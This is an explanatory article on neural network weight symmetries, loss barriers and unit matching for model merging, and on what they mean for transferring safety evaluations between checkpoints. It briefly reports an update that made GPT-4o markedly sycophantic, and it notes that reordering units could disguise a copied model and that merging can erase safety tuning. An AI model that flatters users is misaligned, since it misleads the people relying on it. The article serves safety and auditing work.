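# Neural network weight symmetries and what they imply for interpreting and merging aligned models

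## What it can mean for two models to be the same

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers that represents a photograph or a stretch of text, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs scores for a set of labels or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights determine the function, but many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. A change from one such setting to another is a *symmetry* of the network, much as a quarter turn is a symmetry of a square.

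Weight symmetries matter for AI safety because people in the field often establish a fact about one model and then rely on it for another. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. (Papers on weight symmetry often use "alignment" for pairing up the units of two networks, but *matching* is a clearer term for that.) Two models can be the same in at least five senses, and whether a finding about alignment carries over from one to the other depends on which sense applies.

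### From random numbers to a released model

A layer is made up of units, and those between the input and the output are called hidden units. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−4) = 0.

Training starts from random weights. A *loss* function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. An optimisation procedure, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats. A *checkpoint* is a set of weights saved at any point in this process.

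Training the same architecture twice, with different random initial weights and the examples in a different order, tends to produce two models with nearly identical performance but very different weights. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) argued that much of the difference comes from the order in which each run happens to arrange its hidden units.

Developers of large language models usually build a new product from an existing *base model* rather than from random weights. They train the base model once, on a very large body of text, and then *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *Safety tuning* is fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended.

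Subtracting a base model's weights from the corresponding weights of its fine-tuned version gives a *task vector*, which records what fine-tuning changed. People do arithmetic with task vectors. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes an example in which researchers fine-tuned a model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model, which made the base model less toxic.

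*Merging* means building one model out of several by arithmetic on their weights, and its simplest form is plain averaging. Merging takes little compute and is popular. According to Crisostomi, roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard of Hugging Face, a public repository, are merged. Merging works far more reliably when the original models share a base model, partly because pretraining has already determined which unit does what.

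### A two-unit network and its swapped copy

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong when that order is not settled. Take one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

The first unit multiplies the input by 1 and the second by −1, so the input weights are (1, −1). The output adds twice the first unit to three times the second, so the output weights are (2, 3). At x = 4 the first unit gives 4, the second gives 0, and the output is 8. At x = −4 the first unit gives 0, the second gives 4, and the output is 12. The graph is a V with slope −3 to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right.

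Now swap the two units, each keeping its own input weight and output weight. The input weights become (−1, 1) and the output weights (3, 2). All four numbers in the file have changed. The function has not, since the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Averaging the original with the copy ought to be harmless, then, and it is a disaster:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output at x = 4 | Output at x = −4 |
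|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | (2, 3) | 8 | 12 |
| Swapped copy | (−1, 1) | (3, 2) | 8 | 12 |
| Average of the two | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 | 0 |

The input weights cancel in the average, so both hidden units receive zero for every x. The output weights then multiply only zeros, and the averaged model outputs zero everywhere.

Two hidden units can be ordered in only two ways, but Ainsworth and colleagues estimate that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each has about 10^3498 possible orders. The network computes the same function in every order, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one. Reordering is one of several transformations that preserve a network's function, including some that rescale or rotate the weights.

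### The loss barrier

Researchers measure this kind of failure by walking in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and watching the loss. Write θ_A and θ_B for the two sets of weights, L for the loss, and λ for the fraction of the way travelled. The *loss barrier* is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [ L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1−λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ]

The first term is the loss of the in-between network. The other two subtract the loss it would have if loss changed linearly from one endpoint to the other. *REPAIR* (2022) credits this definition to Entezari and colleagues and adds that the barrier between independently trained networks is typically large. Ainsworth and colleagues and *BUMP* (2026) instead subtract the average of the two endpoint losses. Both assume that the endpoints have about equal loss, in which case the two definitions agree.

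For the toy pair, let the data be x = 1 with target 2 and x = −1 with target 3, and let the loss be the mean squared error. Both endpoints have loss 0. A quarter of the way along, the input weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the output weights are (2.25, 2.75), which gives outputs of 1.125 and 1.375 and a loss of about 1.7. Halfway along, both outputs are 0 and the loss is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, the highest loss on the line. Barriers usually peak at the midpoint, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024).

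The two networks compute the same function, but the barrier between them is 6.5 because their files list the units in different orders. If we undo the swap before measuring the barrier, it is 0.

Two trained networks have *linear mode connectivity* when the barrier between them is near zero, which usually means within the random error of estimating the loss on a finite sample. Because L is an average over chosen data, a low barrier is evidence only about that data. If the data contains no harmful requests, the in-between models may no longer refuse them, even when the barrier is near zero.

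### Five claims in one phrase

| Claim | What has to agree | How one would check |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Every number in the file | Compare the files |
| Same function | The output for every possible input | A proof, or exhaustive testing where the inputs are few |
| Same behaviour on a test set | The outputs, or just the scores, on chosen inputs | Run the test |
| Same mechanism | The internal steps that lead to the output | Record and alter the hidden units |
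| Same lineage | Descent by further training or editing | Training records, or traces left in the weights |

Having the same weights is the strictest of these senses, and it nearly guarantees the next three. The guarantee is incomplete because a model's behaviour can also depend on factors outside its weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substituted models, cites controlled experiments in which the software that runs a model changed its outputs while the weights and sampling settings stayed fixed.

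The swapped toy network computes the same function as the original with different weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls a transformation g of the weights θ a functional symmetry if f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all θ and all x. This definition requires the function to stay the same on every input, but the survey also lists looser notions that require this only on a subset of the data. Those are close to the third claim.

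Two networks can agree on every input in a test set and still differ on others, and no one can test a language model on every input. The network g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) agrees with f on every positive input but outputs 0 where f outputs 12, so testing them on a million positive numbers would not reveal the difference.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) faced this limit when it examined resellers that offer access to well-known models under the official names. It tested statistically whether a reseller's answers and the official model's come from the same distribution. On a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark, the test flagged one reseller's "GPT-5" as different from the official model. This is good evidence that the two differ, but a pass would have been much weaker evidence that they were the same. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof of sameness, since the test covers only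 the samples it used.

Two networks can also compute the same function by different mechanisms. Suppose a third network passes the input directly to the output with weight 2 and adds one hidden unit, giving 2x + 5·ReLU(−x). This equals f for every x. But f uses one hidden unit for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, while the new network computes 2x for every input and uses its hidden unit to correct the result when x is negative, so reordering hidden units cannot turn one network into the other.

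He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an exact case of the same kind in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. One network has four noisy units wired in loops, and the other is a one-way chain. At the delay when the answer appears, their outputs have identical probabilities, but their integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the first and 0 for the second. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish the networks, however many trials are run, but recording one interior unit can tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

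*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each network maps a pixel's coordinates to its colour, so a single image shows the network's whole behaviour. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search steered by people, and the other from ordinary gradient descent. Internally, the evolved network is fairly modular, while the trained one splits single concepts into disconnected pieces.

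Someone built or selected those examples, but ordinary training also produces such differences, at least on small tasks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks of similar structure learn two distinct algorithms for clock-style addition, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, all with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

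Interpreting such counts requires some caution, because the size of the smallest set depends on a cut-off for how well the set must work. In one language model, the size at a strict cut-off rose from two components to three and then returned to two during the second half of training, while accuracy held steady. A difference of one component may mean little more than that a network is close to the cut-off.

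The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) sorts similarity measures into those that compare outputs and those that compare internal activity, and finds that each gives only a partial view.

Lineage concerns a model's history and guarantees none of the other kinds of sameness. A base model and its safety-tuned descendant share a lineage, but the tuning was meant to make them behave differently. Models can also be the same without sharing a lineage, since two people could write down f independently. Such a coincidence is out of the question with billions of weights, so agreement between weights is evidence of copying, and someone trying to hide a copy might want to reorder the units.

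### Claims carried from one checkpoint to another

Developers' safety documents sometimes apply results from one checkpoint to another. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) reports evaluations that the company ran on a "near-final" checkpoint. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports results from the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted, but outside testers evaluated the model's refusal policy on an early snapshot. Neither practice is unreasonable, but both assume that the last stretch of training changed nothing that matters. Readers can't tell from the shared name whether the checkpoints behave the same way.

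In a similar situation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that were in use at once, one in ChatGPT and an older one in the company's coding and work products. It labels them by month, assesses the August version separately, and assigns it the same risk categories as before.

Outsiders usually cannot check any of this. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine companies that serve their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the served model is the one that was evaluated. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to.

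Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a safety claim into two parts: that a system had the claimed property when someone tested it, and that people who later use its name reach the same system. The second part failed for GPT-4o in April 2025, when an update made the model markedly sycophantic and OpenAI rolled it back within four days, all under the same name. Weight symmetry is irrelevant in such cases because the system itself has changed, and matching units between the two versions would not have made the earlier test results apply to the updated one.

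Regulators have also had to choose a sense of "same". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) has a safety chapter that, according to the Commission, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. A provider may skip independent outside evaluation if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the model must score no higher than the reference on light-weight capability benchmarks, within a small margin, and there must be no known difference likely to raise the risk materially. This is the third claim with a safeguard added. A reordered copy of the reference model would rightly pass. A model with equal scores and a different mechanism might also pass if nobody had examined its internals, because the difference would not be known.

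Symmetry does change the answer when a finding refers to a unit by its position. Suppose an auditor of the toy network reports that unit 2 handles negative inputs, and an engineer then deletes unit 2 from the swapped copy. The copy now outputs zero for positive inputs and treats negative ones as before. If the auditor had written "the unit with the negative input weight", the engineer would have deleted the correct unit in either network.

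The same risk applies to decisions about merging. The two toy networks pass the same tests, but their average fails on every input except zero. Two safety-tuned checkpoints from one base model are unlikely to have their units in such different orders, but testing each checkpoint separately still does not test their average.

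## Weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

Swapping the two units of the toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) is the smallest example of a *function-preserving transformation*, or weight symmetry. Larger networks allow many more such changes, and the operations between the weight matrices determine which ones. Units can be reordered when the operation acts on each one separately. Where one matrix directly multiplies the next, almost any change to the first preserves the function, provided the second undoes it.

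### Reordering units

Write z_ℓ for the list of numbers that enters layer ℓ, W_ℓ for the layer's weight matrix, b_ℓ for its biases (constants added to each unit's weighted sum) and σ for a fixed function such as ReLU. The layer computes

z_{ℓ+1} = σ(W_ℓ z_ℓ + b_ℓ)

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a list by P reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, so PᵀP changes nothing. Insert it between this layer and the next:

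W_{ℓ+1} z_{ℓ+1} = W_{ℓ+1} PᵀP σ(W_ℓ z_ℓ + b_ℓ) = (W_{ℓ+1}Pᵀ) σ(PW_ℓ z_ℓ + Pb_ℓ)

The second step works because σ acts on each unit separately, so applying P before or after σ gives the same result. The network therefore computes the same function if we replace W_ℓ with PW_ℓ, b_ℓ with Pb_ℓ and W_{ℓ+1} with W_{ℓ+1}Pᵀ. This reorders the rows of W_ℓ and the columns of W_{ℓ+1} in the same way.

A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, and the counts for different layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of orderings at 10^3498 for three layers of 512 units, and at 10^35160 for VGG16 and 10^55109 for ResNet50, two widely used image classifiers. For comparison, they cite an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

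### Rescaling them

There are only finitely many permutations, but ReLU also allows a continuous change, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

Setting c = 10 for the first unit of the toy network changes the input weights to (10, −1) and the output weights to (0.2, 3), but the function is still f. Averaging the original and rescaled networks fails even though their units are in the same order. The average has input weights (5.5, −1) and output weights (1.1, 3), so at x = 1 it gives 5.5 × 1.1 = 6.05, where both networks give 2. In general, averaging multiplies the rescaled unit's contribution by (2 + c + 1/c)/4, which is 1.125 when c = 2 and more than 25 when c = 100. At x = −1 the average is still correct, since the rescaling left the second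 unit unchanged.

Other functions between the layers allow other changes. ReLU doesn't allow a negative c, but tanh allows c = −1 because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, allows neither rescaling nor sign flips. Doubling its input, for instance, doesn't double its output, since GELU(2) is about 1.95 while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey that one can therefore add the same vector to every row of the weight matrix just before a softmax without changing any other weights.

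### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. Each layer is either a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately, or an attention layer, which moves information between tokens.

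A feed-forward layer is a small network with one hidden layer, so its hidden units can go in any order. With ReLU, each unit also has its own free scaling factor. Many recent models use a design called SwiGLU instead, which computes

W_down [Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. Each hidden unit now has a row in W_gate, a row in W_up and a column in W_down, and reordering must move all three together. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, works out which rescalings remain. The output is proportional to W_up x, so one can multiply W_up by c and divide W_down by c. The gate has to stay as it is, because Swish(cz) does not equal c·Swish(z). According to *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), each hidden unit keeps its own factor, just as with ReLU.

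Rotating the whole space of hidden units would allow a wider range of weight changes. The down-projection could absorb the inverse rotation, which would cancel the original. But the original rotation would have to go into the weights before the gate, and the function in between acts on each unit separately and does not commute with rotations. The weights therefore cannot fully absorb such a rotation, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, and it would remain as an extra step in the running model.

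#### Attention heads

An attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel and add up their results. Since the order of a sum is irrelevant, the heads can go in any order if each one keeps its four matrices. These are W_Q and W_K, which produce a "query" and a "key" for every token, and W_V and W_O, which determine what information moves. The score that token m gives to token n is the dot product of m's query with n's key:

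score = (W_Q x_m)ᵀ(W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_n

The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K affect the attention score only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves that product unchanged. Suppose the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 4), which gives a score of 3 + 8 = 11. Let S add the second entry of the query to the first, so the query becomes (3, 2). The compensating change subtracts the first entry of the key from the second, so the key becomes (3, 1). The score is still 9 + 2 = 11.

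The value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry. A token's value is W_V x, the head averages the values using the softmax of the scores as weights, and W_O maps the average back to the residual stream. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_ON⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible N.

In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) quantifies this freedom. If queries and keys each have D entries and the residual stream has E, the matrices W_Q and W_K together hold 2DE numbers, and D² of those degrees of freedom have no effect on the function. In the usual design, where D is E divided by the number of heads H, the redundant share is 1/(2H), or one-sixteenth for eight heads. Applying a typical S changes every entry of both matrices, so the redundancy is not confined to a particular sixteenth of the entries.

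Biases have to change along with the matrices, so the query bias becomes Sb_Q and the key bias becomes (S⁻¹)ᵀb_K. In the original form of attention, the key bias can take any value without affecting the model's output, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query token, and such a shift doesn't change the result of softmax.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* restricts S and N to rotations, which by Morrow's rough count cover about half of the redundant freedom. The paper also states that permutation accounts for all equivalent weights in plain feed-forward networks. The toy network with input weights (10, −1) shows that this claim is too strong, at least for ReLU.

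#### What rotary encodings and shared keys remove

Attention as described so far ignores word order. The original transformer added a position-dependent vector to each token at the start, which affects none of the symmetries above. Many current models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the tokens:

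score = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ Θ_{n−m} W_K x_n

Here Θ_{n−m} is the rotation for that distance. It sits between S and its inverse, so they cancel only if S commutes with the rotation. In the numerical example, let the distance correspond to a quarter turn, which takes a key (a, b) to (−b, a). The original key (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and the score is −4 + 6 = 2. The altered key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and its score with the altered query (3, 2) is −3 + 6 = 3, so the change now alters the model, although it was harmless without RoPE.

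Rotating and rescaling within each plane still leaves the function unchanged under RoPE, because both operations commute with RoPE's rotation of that plane. This gives two free numbers per plane, or D per head instead of D². One special case is rescaling the whole head by a single factor. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that doubling all of W_Q and halving all of W_K is exact with or without RoPE. RoPE doesn't restrict the changes allowed in W_V and W_O, since it acts only on the scores.

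*Grouped-query attention* also reduces the freedom. To save memory, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change to the shared key matrix requires a matching change in every query head of the group, so there is one S and one N per group instead of per head. We can swap query heads within a group, or swap whole groups, but we cannot move an individual query head to another group.

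Consider a layer with 32 query heads of 128 entries each, in 8 groups. The number of continuous degrees of freedom that have no effect on the function is:

| Design | In queries and keys | In values and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head, no RoPE | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Grouped-query attention, no RoPE | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Grouped-query attention with RoPE | 1,024 | 131,072 |

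If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, the last row comes to about 0.3% of the layer's 42 million attention weights. That is still enough to change every number in W_V and W_O completely.

#### The residual stream

The residual stream runs through the whole model, so its symmetry involves every layer. The model normalises the stream before a layer reads it. Many recent designs do this with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation R leaves that quantity unchanged, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x). *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to show that one can rotate the stream of a trained language model without changing the model's output.

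Every matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_inRᵀ, which undoes the rotation, and every matrix W_out that writes to the stream becomes RW_out. If a layer computes F(x), the rotated layer receives Rx and adds RF(x). Since Rx + RF(x) = R(x + F(x)), the next layer also receives the original stream rotated by R. The table of token vectors writes to the stream and the output matrix reads from it, so they change in the same way. The whole model must use the same R because each layer adds its output directly to the stream.

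RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore folds the gains into neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this subtraction breaks the symmetry because it singles out the direction of the all-ones vector, which a general rotation moves. *SliceGPT* avoids this by rewriting the model with RMSNorm and moving the subtraction into adjacent matrices. The rewritten model computes the same function, but strictly speaking it is a different architecture, not another setting of the original weights.

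Existing compression methods use these rotations. *SliceGPT* rotates the residual stream and then deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices to make the model smaller, and *QuaRot* rotates it so that rounding to four bits causes less error. The rotation alone leaves the model's function unchanged, but the deletion and rounding are approximations whose effect depends on the rotation. Two sets of weights that compute the same function at full precision can therefore behave differently after compression.

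#### LoRA adapters

Many people fine-tune a model by training only a *LoRA adapter*. They freeze a base weight matrix W and train two thin matrices A and B, whose product they add to it, giving W + BA. If A has r rows, then for any invertible r × r matrix g,

(Bg⁻¹)(gA) = BA

Zhao and colleagues give the same algebra for two linear layers with nothing between them. It allows r² free parameters for each adapted matrix, or 256 when r = 16.

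The simplest case is flipping the sign of every number in both A and B. The product BA is unchanged, but averaging the two versions factor by factor gives zero for both, so the resulting adapter does nothing. If the adapter held a model's safety tuning, the average would have lost it. Multiplying out BA in each version before averaging avoids the problem. The base matrix W is frozen and identical in both copies, so nothing remains to match once the factors are multiplied.

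### Four classes of transformation

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, arrange these changes in four classes, each of which they describe as a strict subset of the next:

| Class | Matrices allowed | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorderings | Functions that act on single units, such as GELU and tanh |
| Semi-permutation | Reorderings that may also split a unit into weighted parts | ReLU units, attention heads |
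| Orthogonal | Rotations and reflections | A residual stream with RMSNorm |
| Invertible | Anything that has an inverse | The query–key and value–output products |

A semi-permutation can split one unit into several. Since ReLU(x) = ReLU(0.5x) + ReLU(0.5x), splitting the first unit of the toy network into two half-strength units gives three hidden units with input weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) and output weights (2, 2, 3), and the network still computes f. An attention head can similarly split into two copies with the same scores, whose outputs add up to the original head's output. Splitting makes it possible to compare networks of different widths, which reordering alone cannot do.

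The nesting does not hold literally, though the ordering is a useful guide to how much freedom each component allows. The semi-permutation matrix that splits a unit in half is not orthogonal, because it has a column with entries ½ and ½, whose length is about 0.71 instead of the required 1. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU also has no class of its own. Multiplying one unit by 10 is neither a semi-permutation nor a rotation. It is invertible, but most invertible matrices would change the function of a ReLU layer. Searching only the classes listed for ReLU would therefore miss the transformation that turns (10, −1) back into (1, −1).

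For attention heads, Theus and colleagues avoid the search over invertible matrices by comparing the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V directly. Rewriting the factors doesn't change these products, at least in attention without RoPE. With RoPE, the score also depends on the rotation between the factors, so the altered head in the example above gives a different score from the original even though both have the same product W_QᵀW_K.

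### Is the list complete?

If a listed symmetry relates two networks, they compute the same function. An auditor would often like the converse to hold too, so that a listed symmetry relates any two networks that compute the same function. The third network of the previous section, 2x + 5·ReLU(−x), shows that the converse fails when the architectures differ. For a fixed architecture, mathematicians have proved the converse in several cases.

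For feed-forward networks with tanh, the survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that, under known conditions, reordering units and flipping signs account for all the weight changes that leave the function unchanged. ReLU networks can have other symmetries, called hidden symmetries. For example, ReLU(0·x + 0) and ReLU(0·x − 1) both output zero for every input, yet no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. With a single hidden layer, hidden symmetries arise only in degenerate cases, such as when two units switch on along exactly the same boundary, but they are a real possibility in deeper networks. Experiments cited in the survey found them less likely in wide networks and more likely in deep ones.

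For attention, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved a converse for a single layer without RoPE. They assume that

- queries, keys and values have no more entries than the residual stream;
- each head's query–key product and value–output product have the highest rank that their dimensions allow;
- within each layer, no two heads have the same query–key product.

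Two such layers then compute the same function on sequences of every length only if we can turn the first into the second by reordering heads and applying an invertible S and N within each head.

The proof uses the fact that heads with distinct query–key products cannot cancel one another, so if a sum of such heads is zero for every input, each has a value–output product of zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of heads that is zero for every input. A head whose query–key product had no counterpart in the other layer would then need a value–output product of zero, which the rank condition rules out. The heads of the two layers therefore pair off, with equal products in each pair, and S and N follow from standard linear algebra.

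Without the conditions, other weight changes can also leave the function unchanged. If two heads have identical query–key products, they average the tokens in the same way, and only the sum of their value–output products affects the result. One could then shift part of one head's value–output product to the other head, which no listed symmetry does. If W_V always produces a zero in some entry, the weights that multiply that entry can take any value.

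*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to RoPE. The extension holds when the four matrices of each head have full rank and the heads differ in their scores for at least one distance between tokens. The only weight changes that then leave the function unchanged are reordering the heads, applying one rotation and rescaling per plane to queries and keys, and applying any invertible change to values and outputs.

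Both papers observe that randomly chosen weights satisfy the conditions with certainty or near certainty. The conditions can therefore be expected to hold at the start of training, but this is weaker evidence that they hold at the end. Training could make two heads nearly identical, and the weights of such a pair can be changed in ways that leave the network's function almost unchanged.

The larger gap is that these theorems cover only one attention layer. According to the 2026 paper, there is no known complete characterisation across the layers of a deep model. For a whole language model, then, finding a symmetry that relates two checkpoints proves that they compute the same function, but failing to find one leaves open whether their functions differ.

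### Symmetries that hold only on some inputs

The symmetries described so far are exact, meaning they hold for any input. Other weight changes would change a layer's output on arbitrary inputs, but don't change it on the inputs the layer actually receives.

If a unit's two inputs are equal throughout the training data, input weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same effect on that data, because each gives four times the common value. On the input (1, 0), however, the first gives 3 and the second gives 1. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies this situation in general. Data and internal representations often lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, and any weight change that has no effect within that space is a symmetry for those inputs.

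If an exact symmetry relates two models, every result about behaviour applies to both, including results on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An approximate symmetry doesn't guarantee this, because approximately equivalent models are most likely to differ on unusual inputs, and people look for such inputs when they write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

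#### Networks built without symmetry

Researchers have also tried to remove permutation symmetry by design, so that separate training runs put the same feature in the same unit. Several of these schemes replace a layer's weight matrix W with

F + D ⊙ W

where F and D are fixed parts of the architecture and training adjusts only W. In *W-asymmetric* networks, a mask holds some of the weights at random constants, in a different pattern for each unit. A scheme called *syre* adds a random constant to every weight and slightly varies the scale of each. Sparse networks, in which D sets many connections to zero, fit the same formula.

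A suitable mask removes every exact permutation symmetry, but Bürgin and colleagues show that units may still be interchangeable on the data. If a mask cuts a unit off from one pixel, the unit can often recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels, and so compute whatever an unmasked unit would.

They therefore ask how large the weights must be for a given unit to compute a given feature. One of their examples has four inputs, and the fourth is always the third multiplied by a small number ε. A unit connected to the third input can read that signal with a weight of 1, while a unit connected only to the fourth needs a weight of 1/ε, which is 100 when ε = 0.01. Training tends to favour small weights, so the first unit will usually learn the feature in every run. When ε = 0, the second unit cannot compute it.

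According to the analysis, fixed weights determine the units' roles only when the constants in F are large compared with the trained part and the data vary in enough directions. With m units and data that vary in k dimensions, the smallest gap between the fixed parts of any two units shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−2/k) as the layer widens. For 1,000 units, that factor is about 0.87 when k = 100 but one millionth when k = 1. When k = 1, some pairs of units are therefore almost interchangeable despite the built-in asymmetry. These results are for one layer at a time, under the assumption that the inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace.

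Strong asymmetry also limits what a network can learn. If the fixed weights dominate, training cannot move the units far from their random starting features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in this condition cannot approximate certain functions well.

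## How the units of two networks are matched

*Matching* is the search for the function-preserving transformation that brings one network closest to another. If the second network is a copy of the first with its units reordered, the right transformation makes their weights identical. Separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so matching can only find a best fit, which depends on how closeness is measured.

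Ainsworth and colleagues compare three criteria for matching units: similar activations, similar weights, and low loss after averaging the two networks' weights. Each method takes two networks, A and B, with the same architecture and returns a permutation matrix P_ℓ for every hidden layer ℓ of B.

### Matching by activations

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. To match by activations, run both networks on the same examples and record layer ℓ in two tables, Z_A and Z_B, with a row for each unit and a column for each example. Then reorder the rows of Z_B to resemble those of Z_A as closely as possible:

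P_ℓ = the permutation P that minimises ‖Z_A − PZ_B‖²

The bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squares of all entries. Reordering doesn't change the size of Z_B, so the same P also maximises the overlap between the tables. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix Z_A Z_Bᵀ is the overlap between A's unit i and B's unit j, computed by multiplying their activations on each example and adding up the products. Finding P means choosing one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. This is a *linear assignment problem*, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of units.

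The toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) and its swapped copy can be matched using the examples x = 1 and x = −1. On these examples, the original's two units output (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the copy's units output (0, 1) and (1, 0). The score matrix is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so keeping the copy's units in order scores 0 and swapping them scores 2.

The method takes little computation. It requires running each network once over the data, often over only part of it, and then solving one independent assignment problem per layer.

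This method fails when the examples are poorly chosen. Suppose two of a network's units respond only to negative inputs and all the examples are positive. Both units output zero on every example, so every score that involves them is zero and the algorithm pairs them arbitrarily. For the same reason, examples without harmful requests cannot determine how to pair units that are active only on harmful requests.

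Sometimes no example inputs are available for matching units. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of federated learning, in which many parties train copies of a model on private data and a central server, which has no data to run the models on, averages their weights.

### Matching by weights

Weight matching needs only the weights of the two networks, A and B. It assumes that two units with similar input and output weights probably perform the same function. The method reorders B's units to minimise the squared distance between all of A's weights and B's, which is equivalent to maximising their dot product.

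For the toy pair, the score of two units is the product of their input weights plus the product of their output weights. Each unit appears below with its input weight first and its output weight second:

| | Copy's unit 1: (−1, 3) | Copy's unit 2: (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original's unit 1: (1, 2) | −1 + 6 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Original's unit 2: (−1, 3) | 1 + 9 = 10 | −1 + 6 = 5 |

Keeping the order unchanged picks the diagonal and scores 5 + 5 = 10. Swapping scores 5 + 10 = 15. The squared weights in each file add up to 15, so the squared distance is 30 minus twice the score, and the swap lowers it from 10 to 0. The top row is tied, so the original's unit 1 gets whichever partner the bottom row leaves, since both units can't have the same one.

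#### Why depth makes it hard

With one hidden layer, weight matching is a single linear assignment problem. With two, the score becomes

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The middle term contains both permutations, because P₁ reorders the columns of W₂ᴮ while P₂ reorders its rows. The best choice of each depends on the other.

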